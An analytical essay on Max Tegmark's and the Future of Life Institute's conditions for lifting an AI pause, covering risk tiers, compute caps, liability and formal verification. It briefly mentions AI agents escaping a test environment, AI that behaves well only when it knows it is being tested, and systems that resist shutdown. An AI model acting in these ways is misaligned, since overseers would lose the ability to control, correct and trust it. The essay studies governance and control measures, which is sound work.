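# Provable safety as the condition for lifting an AI pause: the position of Max Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

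## What Tegmark and FLI have asked for since the 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from artificial intelligence, biotechnology and nuclear weapons. It became widely known in March 2023, when it published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. No pause followed, but FLI has kept asking for a stop of some kind. Each time it has given some release condition, meaning something developers must show or others must agree to before the work goes ahead. This condition has changed several times since 2023, in how strict it is and in who would judge whether it is met.

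Two physicists, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, have led FLI since the letter appeared. Tegmark, an MIT professor whose research group works on AI safety, was then its president, and Aguirre, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, was its executive director. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page now lists Tegmark as founder and chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

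### A pause first, then an approval regime

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called for governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

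The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where it tells a jury how sure it has to be. It doesn't limit how large a risk may be, since an engineer can be quite certain that a machine has a 5% chance of exploding. FLI's footnote to the phrase confuses certainty with the size of the risk by citing as a precedent the OECD's AI principles, under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". The letter sets six months as the minimum length of the pause, but the signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished by then. FLI seems to have expected the work to take longer. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

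In September, Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing one. He wanted governments to create "an FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines. A company would have to wait until it had convinced experts that its system was safe and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The March proposal had been for a pause to allow time for writing standards, whereas this one put the standards first and made the pause whatever delay they caused. Tegmark has kept to this version ever since, and it does not need a pause of fixed length.

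### AGI as an unapproved drug

Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) is his fullest account of how approval would work. He wrote it to oppose the "entente" strategy, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had argued for. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly to gain a lead over rivals such as China. Tegmark calls this a suicide race because he thinks both sides lose control if either finishes.

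His alternative distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI) from tool AI. AGI is AI "capable of performing essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level", a definition he takes from the AI researcher Shane Legg. Tool AI is "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". Governments would let companies proceed at full speed with every tool that meets national safety standards. Harmless tools would face little or no regulation, and dangerous ones a lot. AGI does not yet count as a tool because nobody knows how to control it, so its deployment would be "paused in the same sense as sales are paused" for a drug awaiting approval. A company that works out how to control AGI could sell it.

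To get approval, a developer would need "quantitative safety guarantees", meaning stated upper limits on the probability of given harms, with evidence for the figures. Tegmark doesn't specify a limit for AGI. He says developers would generally have to provide the guarantee before deployment, but for AGI that may be uncontrollable, they would have to provide it before development, as with bioengineering work that could start a pandemic.

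The second deadline is much harder to meet. Albergotti had already asked whether it is too late to stop a system once it exists and is ready for testing. Tegmark answered by pointing to biosafety laboratories, where research on dangerous pathogens happens, if at all, under close government oversight. But researchers in those laboratories can examine the pathogen, whereas a guarantee given before development has to rest on the system's design, because there is no finished system to test. That pushes the developer towards mathematical proof, which Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had proposed in 2023.

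Tegmark's case for such a demanding rule starts from his expectation that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He says the actual year is irrelevant to the argument. To support the claim that AGI is coming soon, he can point to forecasts that had shortened from decades to a few years. For the claim that control will take longer, he relies more on his own judgement of the field. He argues that most safety work on language models trains them "not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things". He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, code and other software, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. The challenge is fair, but the lack of a plan in 2024 shows only that the problem was unsolved then. His argument also needs an estimate of how long a solution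 will take, and he has little basis for one beyond the field's slow progress.

He places the burden of proof on the seller partly because companies that sold tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol all played down the dangers. If a company cannot sell AGI until it can control it, the company also has a reason to pay for research on control, much as drug makers pay for clinical trials. This incentive should work as long as companies think they can meet the standard, but a company that thinks the guarantee is impossible would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

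The remaining premise is that waiting does little harm. Tegmark writes that tool AI can speed up medical research, cut road deaths and help stabilise the climate, and that "another couple of decades" without AGI would be worth it. This premise is weaker than it looks, because he defines tools by whether people can control them, not by how capable they are. It therefore depends on how much AI can do before control fails. If the best medical research turns out to need autonomous agents whose behaviour nobody can guarantee, people would die because of the wait. Tegmark's answer is that nothing AGI adds could justify risking a permanent loss of control. That is convincing for someone who thinks such a loss fairly likely, but someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand has to weigh it against the harm of waiting, and may disagree with him.

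### The comparison with drugs, engines and reactors

Tegmark argues that his request is not unusual by comparing it to three existing approval processes. He says drug makers must quantify benefits and side effects, engine makers must quantify the failure rate (currently below 0.0001% per hour), and reactor builders must quantify the risk of a meltdown (currently below 0.0001% per year).

Tegmark's own percentages both equal one in a million, but the limit for the engine is per hour and the limit for the reactor is per year. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, an engine running continuously at its limit would have a nearly 1% chance of failing, more than eight thousand times the limit for the reactor. The difference makes sense because an airliner can usually keep flying after losing an engine, while a meltdown can force a region to evacuate. A regulator therefore could not take a limit for AGI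 directly from these precedents. If anything, they suggest that the limit should fall as the potential harm grows, which would put the limit for losing human control over the future far below one in a million.

An engine or a reactor has to stay under a fixed limit on risk, however useful it is, whereas a drug has to offer benefits that outweigh its risks, as Tegmark himself described the test to Albergotti. A regulator applying the drug test can approve something quite dangerous, such as a highly toxic chemotherapy drug. An AI developer facing that test could argue that cures and economic growth justify some chance of catastrophe, a trade Tegmark refuses. His position fits the reactor comparison better, although he uses the drug comparison most.

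The industries also get their numbers in different ways. Drug makers count side effects in trial patients, and engine makers can count failures over many hours of running. Nuclear engineers can't measure a meltdown rate of one in a million per year by counting, because the world's roughly 400 power reactors would take about 2,500 years to accumulate a million reactor-years. They instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and backup systems. Regulators couldn't measure the risk of an AGI takeover by counting cases either. But a trained neural network has no set of separate parts with known failure rates, so an AI developer would need another way to estimate the risk.

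### From guarantees to consensus

A year after the essay, FLI changed its conditions for going ahead. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would stay in place until a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". By superintelligence it means AI that would do far better than any human at "essentially all cognitive tasks", a higher threshold than Tegmark's AGI. More than 71,000 people have signed. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the early signatories.

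In February 2025, between the essay and the Statement, FLI published safety standards that sort AI systems into risk tiers. The four documents differ on nearly every term of the stop.

| Document | What stops | For how long | Who decides | What lifts the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories with outside experts; governments if that fails | Not stated; the aim is protocols that make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" |
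| *The Hopium Wars*, October 2024 | Deployment of AGI, and development where it may be uncontrollable | Until approval | National regulators | Quantitative safety guarantees |
| FLI's safety standards, February 2025 | AI strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence at once | Open-ended | Regulators | Evidence of controllability as strict as the risk demands |
| FLI's Statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Open-ended | Nobody named | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in |

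The Statement asks for scientific consensus rather than proof, so it demands less mathematics and more persuasion. Scientists might agree that a design is safe after long testing and good theoretical work, without a theorem or an agreed probability, and that would satisfy the Statement. A developer with a flawless, machine-checked proof could still fall short if experts doubted that the property it proved is what people mean by safety.

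The Statement also changes who decides. A regulator approves or rejects one company's application, but there is no such process for a consensus, and the Statement does not specify whose opinion counts or who would announce that agreement exists. "Broad" presumably allows for some dissent. When asked in 2023 about signatories who had hedged their support, FLI's staff replied in the institute's FAQs that they did not think "full consensus on all the difficult issues is possible". Public buy-in is separate from the safety evidence, since voters could reject a system that every expert trusts.

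FLI itself has not distinguished between these ideas. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release in the version now on FLI's website, describes a prohibition that lasts until the technology "is reliably safe and controllable". That condition is about the technology itself, while the Statement's is about what scientists think of it.

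### What the 64% measures

FLI published a poll alongside the Statement, and its best-known finding is that 64% of Americans want superintelligence held back until it is safe. The poll, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", including a note that its proponents expect enormous benefits and its critics extreme risks.

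The 64% appears under the heading "Opinion on how advanced AI should be developed". It includes the 30% of adults who think nobody should ever develop the technology, which leaves about 34% who would allow it only after developers confirm that they can control it and make it safe. Both groups would presumably support a prohibition today, so 64% is a reasonable measure of support for one. Support for lifting the prohibition once safety is confirmed is closer to a third.

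The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) mentions both the people who want to wait and those who said never. Hardin gives 64% as the share who want to wait for "scientific agreement", without mentioning the people who said never. In the same release, Tegmark says that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 5% who want development as quickly as possible from 100%. If so, his 95% includes everyone who was unsure and about 11% who are content to leave superhuman AI to normal business processes. The survey also found that 64% support an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, which is a different result from the 64% Hardin cites.

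A later poll used wording closer to the Statement's. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely voters agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, and 9% disagreed. This is better evidence of public support for the condition itself, though people tend to agree with an appealing principle when they are shown no alternative.

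### The condition in 2026

FLI put the same principle into *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that March, with a weaker condition. The Statement requires a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably", while the Declaration requires only a consensus that this "can be done". The newer condition is easier to satisfy because scientists could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would use it. For highly autonomous systems "where controllability is not obvious", the Declaration adds a review before development by overseers who can prohibit them. It also bans some designs without giving any condition for lifting the ban, including systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. Perhaps none of this wording should be given too much weight, because the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. Next to the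 Declaration, FLI also describes its 69% as people who want superintelligence prohibited "until proven safe", which makes the condition proof again instead of consensus.

Tegmark still supports the approval model. In September he told Cirrone (2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*) that he wants an "FDA for AI". He also debated the computer scientist Oren Etzioni about that summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) reports that the two disagreed over whether to blame rogue AI or human error, but agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work.

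Aguirre's demand that autumn was stricter than the Declaration's. During the UN General Assembly, he urged every country to license AI companies and make them "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" before development and again before release (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). He also wanted a halt to work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself, but he gave no condition for ending it and did not mention scientific consensus or public buy-in. The demand for a guarantee reappears here, this time for AI systems in general, but Aguirre attached no probability to it and did not explain how a company would establish it.

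## The rules that FLI and Aguirre proposed in 2025

Aguirre had been more specific eighteen months earlier. In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) set out risk tiers and what a developer would have to submit in each. A month later, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposed nearly the same tiers and added a method for counting computation, a liability scheme and a route to an international agreement. He presents the essay as his personal opinion, though compatible with FLI's position.

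### How the tiers work

Both texts sort AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, whose initials spell AGI. A strongly autonomous system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, as a trading bot does. A strongly general system has a wide scope, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. A strongly intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general system must do so across a broad range of tasks to qualify.

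The number of strong properties a system has determines its tier, from 0 to 3. Tier 4 depends only on computation, which both texts count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Tier | Trigger | Before training (both texts) | Before deployment: FLI | Before deployment: Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, with testers trying to make the system misbehave | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
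| 2 | Two strong properties | Registration with the national authority | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level | A safety case with the same limit, plus independent audits |
| 3 | All three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal verification that the system meets its specifications | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk and meets the specifications |
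| 4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP for training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | No training until countries agree to lift the cap | No deployment until countries agree to lift the cap | Same as FLI |

Counting properties is a simple but rough way to judge danger. FLI lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games and Atari games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. MuZero would therefore be in tier 2, and its developer would have to give regulators a numerical limit on the risk of major harm. An AI that knew as much as the best virologists but could do nothing else would be in tier 1. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that such a system should probably go in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive.

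### Proof or a safety case for AGI

For AGI, FLI would require formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do. The specification would have to cover cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use and a kill-switch that nobody can remove. The developer would also have to prove that the system will never resist being turned off. FLI hopes that AI will soon be able to write code that puts the abilities neural networks have learned into a form people can verify. It doesn't propose to prove these properties about today's networks themselves.

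Aguirre lists the same specifications, including the kill-switch, and adds alignment with human values, but he does not insist on a formal proof. Under his rules, a developer submits a safety case, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case must guarantee that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of his chapter on tools, defines a guarantee as a probability together with "a reason to believe that number". A proof is one such reason, and Aguirre suspects that little else will be strong enough, though he calls proving things about AI a very ambitious programme.

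Suppose a developer puts the chance of losing control at one in ten million per year, and supports the figure with long testing, hardware limits and proofs about a few components. A regulator could accept this under Aguirre's rule but would have to reject it under FLI's. Even a complete proof might not be enough for Aguirre's rule, because it would show that the system meets its specification but not how likely it is that the specification left something out or that a chip will fail. Neither text specifies what level of risk regulators should authorise, so the strictness of Aguirre's rule depends heavily on the level someone else chooses.

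Both tables require the guarantee at the same stage, which is later than Tegmark wanted in 2024. He wanted it before the development of any AGI that might be uncontrollable. Under the tables, a developer can train an AGI once the authority has approved a plan, and needs the proof or safety case only for deployment. Aguirre seems undecided about this. In his main text he asks for quantitative guarantees "before development" at the top end, and in a footnote he warns that it is dangerous to build a system and then decide whether it is deeply unsafe. Requiring the guarantee before development fits his argument better, since a system can escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

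What counts as deployment is also unclear. Approval has to come from the authorities "wherever the system can be used", which could include the offices of the company that built it. If internal use doesn't count, a company could run an AGI internally for years with only an approved plan.

### The compute cap and how it could be lifted

The cap in tier 4 is a backstop for cases where the tiers fail. Aguirre admits that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk. He favours capping computation because regulators can measure it. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers could build in security features that reveal a chip's location or stop it working unless a regulator renews its licence.

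Aguirre's method counts all the computation that could have affected a system's output, back to the point where a person made a significant change to the input. This includes preparing the training data and training any other model that supplied it. If a company trains a large model with 8×10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with another 3×10²⁶, the smaller model counts as 1.1×10²⁷ and exceeds the cap. Without this rule, a company could use most of the computation to train a "teacher" model and report only what it used to train the final one. Computation spent on trial models that people looked at and discarded does not count.

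The limit on running a system, 10²⁰ FLOP per second, is about what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do at Aguirre's conversion rate. A cluster working at that speed would reach the training cap in about 116 days. The speed limit exists because a system that thinks much faster than people is hard to supervise, even if it was trained with modest compute. By Aguirre's definitions, a team of cooperating agents would share one limit, while unrelated conversations with the same chatbot would presumably count separately because they don't affect one another.

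When Aguirre wrote, the cap would not have stopped any existing model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the first model to pass even 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch extrapolated from the trend and expected around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

Proving that a system is safe does not exempt its developer from the compute cap. FLI says only that the prohibition lasts until an "internationally agreed lift of compute cap", and names no test for governments to apply. Governments could therefore keep the cap even after a developer proved its system safe, or lift it for commercial reasons without any proof.

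Aguirre describes more of the procedure in an appendix. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise the cap if it judged that safe and advisable, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". This is the closest either text comes to making proof the condition for lifting the cap, though the word "say" makes it only a suggestion.

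The same appendix would also allow the US pause to be lifted for a reason unrelated to safety. Before any agreement exists, the US government would ask companies to stop training runs above the cap and encourage other countries to do the same, warning them that the US pause "may be lifted should they choose not to comply". This is a sensible bargaining move, because American companies are more likely to accept a pause if rivals cannot exploit it indefinitely. But FLI argues in its standards that uncontrollable AGI threatens the country that builds it more than any adversary does. If that is right, a rival's refusal gives the United States no reason to lift its pause, and a rival that shares this view has little reason to believe the threat.

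### Liability in the meantime

New regulation takes time (the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years), so Aguirre proposes that legislators clarify liability first. Anyone who creates or operates an AI that is highly autonomous, general and capable would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm without the victim having to prove fault. The companies involved would be jointly liable. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

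A developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability through one of several safe harbours. They cover systems that are weak, narrow or passive, and systems that use at most a tenth of the computation that the caps allow. Another covers a system that is "provably safe", or for which a risk analysis shows negligible expected harm. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the developer's safety case, but a claim based on computation would need only credible estimates.

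Under these rules, a safety proof is therefore worth money to a company even before a regulator requires one. This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay for damage greater than its assets, and no court would exist after human extinction to hold it liable. Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for large-scale risks, and he would also let judges order a halt to dangerous work.

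### AlphaFold, o3 and a coding agent of late 2026

FLI itself assigns three systems to tiers. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is in tier 1 because it is better than any human at that one task but neither autonomous nor general. OpenAI's GPT-3 is also in tier 1, because it was general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that FLI described in February 2025 as recently released, is in tier 2 because it is both general and intelligent.

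Anthropic's Claude Fable is a good test of the tiers at the end of 2026. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives version 5.1 a score of 167 on software engineering, against 164 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable is at least as general as GPT-4, which FLI already counts as strongly general, and it would be hard to call it less intelligent than o3. The remaining criterion is autonomy. A coding agent comes close to FLI's definition because it writes programs, runs them and corrects its own mistakes over many steps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building themselves.

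Anthropic could dispute the last point by arguing that its oversight is "significant", which would keep Fable in tier 2, since it also measures how well it can oversee its agents and intervene in what they do. The argument would fail under Aguirre's table, where a system is strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it work without oversight. It would probably fail under FLI's too, since customers can leave a coding agent to work alone.

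Fable therefore belongs in tier 3 if it is under the compute cap. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov suggested that Fable is an exception and assumed 3×10²⁶ FLOP for version 5.0. This is an outsider's guess, and Nesov thinks version 5.2 is the same model with further training. But Fable would exceed the cap only if the true figure were more than three times Nesov's.

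To train Fable, Anthropic would have needed the US authority to approve a safety and security plan. To release the model under FLI's rules, Anthropic would have to submit a formal proof that Fable meets every specification, including that it will never resist being turned off, and get the proof certified in each country where the model is available. Under Aguirre's rules, Anthropic would have to submit a safety case with a numerical limit on the risk of major harm and evidence that the specifications hold. It would also have to report the computation used, because his reporting threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Neither table has a transitional rule for products already on sale.

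The result also shows how low the threshold for tier 3 is. FLI calls every system in that tier AGI, but a system can qualify by matching experts across a broad range of tasks. Tegmark's 2024 definition of AGI required essentially all cognitive tasks, and many people who would put Fable in tier 3 would not say it meets that definition.

Fable's successor could fall in tier 4. Nesov expects a larger model, whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027, to need about 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. In that tier, no safety case or proof that Anthropic submitted on its own would be enough.

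The same cap nevertheless allows more capable systems than it did in 2025, because developers now get more from the same computation. Aguirre foresaw this, citing a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He says that a limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend. At that rate, abilities that took 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 would take about 2×10²⁶ by December 2026. Going by Nesov's figure, an agency that had lowered the cap to match would have put Fable in tier 4.

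The safe harbour for small models became outdated even faster. Its limit on training compute can be no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP, and Aguirre meant staying under the limit to be a sign that a system was not especially dangerous. By Anthropic's count, most of this year's Claude models are below 10²⁶, including some that advanced the frontier. They could be exempt from strict liability if they also ran slowly enough, unless Aguirre's broader method of counting compute put them over the limit. In the same public statement, according to IT之家, McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ can miss capable models, and that since June Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers' models. He also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

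One alternative is to limit a measure closer to capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would agree on a series of limits and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a set standard. They could not use better algorithms to get around these limits, as they can with limits on computation, because better algorithms also lower the loss. But pretraining loss is measured before the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it could miss much of what makes a coding agent dangerous. Unlike FLI's table, Pachocki's proposal ties each limit to progress in safety.

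### What counts as a tool

FLI and Aguirre want companies to build "tool AI" instead of uncontrollable AGI, but they define the term differently. FLI defines it as AI that people can control with the level of assurance required for its tier, so an AGI with the required proof would count as tool AI. Aguirre mostly means systems that don't combine high levels of all three properties. He admits that such systems are hard to engineer, because increasing one property very far tends to increase the others.

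Tegmark had already defended a definition like FLI's in the comments under *The Hopium Wars*. Gordon Worley asked him about arguments that tool AI is no safer than other AI, because a system with almost any goal may seek power and people can do great harm with a tool they fully control. Tegmark replied that he had defined tool AI as controllable, so regulators would prohibit the release of anything without a quantitative guarantee. For dangerous tools that people can control, he pointed to the existing limits on who may use plastic explosives.

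Worley still objected that most people expect a tool to be like a hammer, which does nothing on its own, whereas Tegmark's definition would include agents that act independently as long as someone could control them in some sense. Worley therefore thought that "tool AI" was a new name for what the field already calls safe, aligned or controllable AI, and that the strategy amounted to "build AI safely" without enough detail to act on.

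Worley is right about the name, since going full speed with tool AI means building whatever passes the test. The complaint about detail was fair in October 2024 but is weaker now, because FLI's tiers specify what a developer must submit and who must approve it. Judging a system by the evidence of control also has some merit, because a rule that allowed only hammer-like systems would exclude every coding agent, however strong the evidence that people could control it.

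Another commenter, whom Tegmark addressed as Tamsin, objected that people can use a controllable tool to build an uncontrollable one, and that a harmless superassistant would be "one query away from outputting world-ending code". Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would presumably ban fully unrestricted superassistants and allow more limited ones, and asked which standards the commenter would propose.

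His answer concedes more than he acknowledges, because an assistant that writes whatever its user asks for is perfectly controllable, so a ban on it has to rest on something else. FLI's standards partly address this by requiring an AGI to be robust to malicious use. In tier 2, the developer would have to include this danger in its estimate of major harm, which means predicting what its customers will try to build. The compute cap also helps, because someone who has the code for a world-ending system may still need a huge cluster to train it. That protection weakens as training becomes cheaper, and AI companies are already using their own tools to make it cheaper.

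## Whether the required proof can be produced

FLI's tier 3 rules would require a formal proof before anyone could release an AGI. Tegmark has wanted something close to this since 2023 because he thinks testing cannot show that a disaster is unlikely enough when the acceptable risk is tiny and someone may be trying to cause one.

### What testing can show

Suppose a regulator adopts the limit that Tegmark quotes for nuclear reactors and asks for evidence that an AI system causes a catastrophe less than once per million years of operation. If the true rate were once per million years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in n years would be about e^(−n/1,000,000). That chance falls to 5% after about three million years, so the regulator would need that many years of operation without a catastrophe to support the limit at 95% confidence. A million copies of the system could accumulate them in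 three years.

Testing looks less hopeless for AI than for reactors because a popular model could reach a million copies, but the calculation assumes that copies fail independently and that the test resembles later use. Copies of one model share all its flaws, so a million of them could behave well for three years and then fail together when something new happens.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely. It concludes that the car's failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. This is true only at about 63% confidence, since a car with that failure rate would complete a million miles without failure 37% of the time. The paper adds that the conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively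 around such cars. An AI system could also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

The statistics are even less useful against attackers. In the comments under Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay that criticises the whole approach, Omohundro accepts that testing can limit the probability of errors when ordinary use resembles the test. But he argues that an attacker looks for the odd input that nobody tried. Tegmark said in his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI* that "trying is not enough" against a superintelligent adversary, and that he wants the harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

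### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) describes how to build AI systems that are provably safe. An AI first learns to do a task, usually by training a neural network. An AI then rewrites what the network has learned as proof-carrying code, ordinary software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Finally, manufacturers build chips and other devices that will not run any code whose proof fails the check. People keep control of the specification, and AI helps them notice what they have left out.

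Nobody has to trust the AI that writes the code, because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A complete checker for the proof language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in an afternoon. Even if the AI is hostile and its program and proof are too long for anyone to read, a correct checker will not accept a proof of a false theorem.

The deployed system would generally not be a neural network, since Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify. They argue that little would be lost, because conventional software could do the same job as a trained network. Neural networks are good at learning because small changes to their parameters produce small changes in their output, so training can improve them step by step, but this advantage no longer matters once training is over.

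They also claim that their approach is the only one that can guarantee control. They argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is correct for a machine with finite memory, because one could in principle prove any true property by checking every state the machine can reach. But 300 bits of memory have more possible states than the observable universe has atoms, so a proof can exist that no human or AI can find.

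### The DNA synthesiser

The paper's main example is a terrorist group that asks an AGI to design a deadly virus and then hires a laboratory to make it. Requiring proofs would block the group at every stage. Chips would run only certified programs, the AI that designs molecules would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety.

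A customer would submit a DNA sequence to the synthesiser with a proof that the sequence is safe for humans. A checker inside the machine's tamper-resistant hardware would unlock the machine if every step of the proof was valid. Someone would first have to define "safe for humans" mathematically. The definition would need to cover what the sequence does in a human cell, how it might spread and what else a buyer could insert it into. Tegmark and Omohundro do not offer such a definition. They suggest starting with easier specifications, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

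Dickson argues that the definition is out of reach. He says that precisely predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating it inside a whole human body for years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and one of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

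Omohundro replied that he had a simpler scheme in mind, in which a governing body would sign safe sequences cryptographically and the synthesiser would print only sequences with a valid signature. Engineers could write that specification today, and it would be an improvement, because by his account anyone can buy a synthesiser without such controls for a few thousand dollars. But the proof would then show only that the synthesiser enforces the signature check. Whether a signed sequence is safe would depend on the judgement of the body that signed it, as it does in existing biosafety laboratories.

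Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 position paper, tries to include the biology in the proof. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests checking every protein that a virus encodes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, it cannot infect people. She accepts that this cautious test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and says it is too hard for current technology. The test is a much better target than simulating a body, but it covers only human infection, so a sequence that encodes a toxin, or a virus that destroys crops, could pass.

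### What AI could prove by late 2026

AI has made the most progress on writing proofs, which used to be the bottleneck. In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported how often AI could write both a program and its proof when people supplied only the specification. It succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44% in Rust, and 27% in Lean, a language mostly used for mathematical proofs.

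These figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. A task counts as solved if any of nine AI models solved it, so the figures are higher than any one model achieved.

| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
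| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The tasks are also small, with most requiring a single function and solutions typically taking fewer than 100 lines. In a sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% had specifications too weak to capture what their writers meant, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. In roughly a quarter of the sampled solutions, then, the AI had validly proved that its code met a flawed specification.

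In his talk, Tegmark also cites a rise from 68% to 96% in one year on the easier task of getting an existing program verified. The 68% came from the best single model in *DafnyBench* (2024), while the 96% again combines several models. A fairer comparison is with the best single model in 2025, which reached 89%, still a large gain. Dafny could verify 27% of these programs without AI. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that repeats the comparison, calls this an improvement in "localized Dafny proof repair", meaning that the AI fills in missing hints in a short program.

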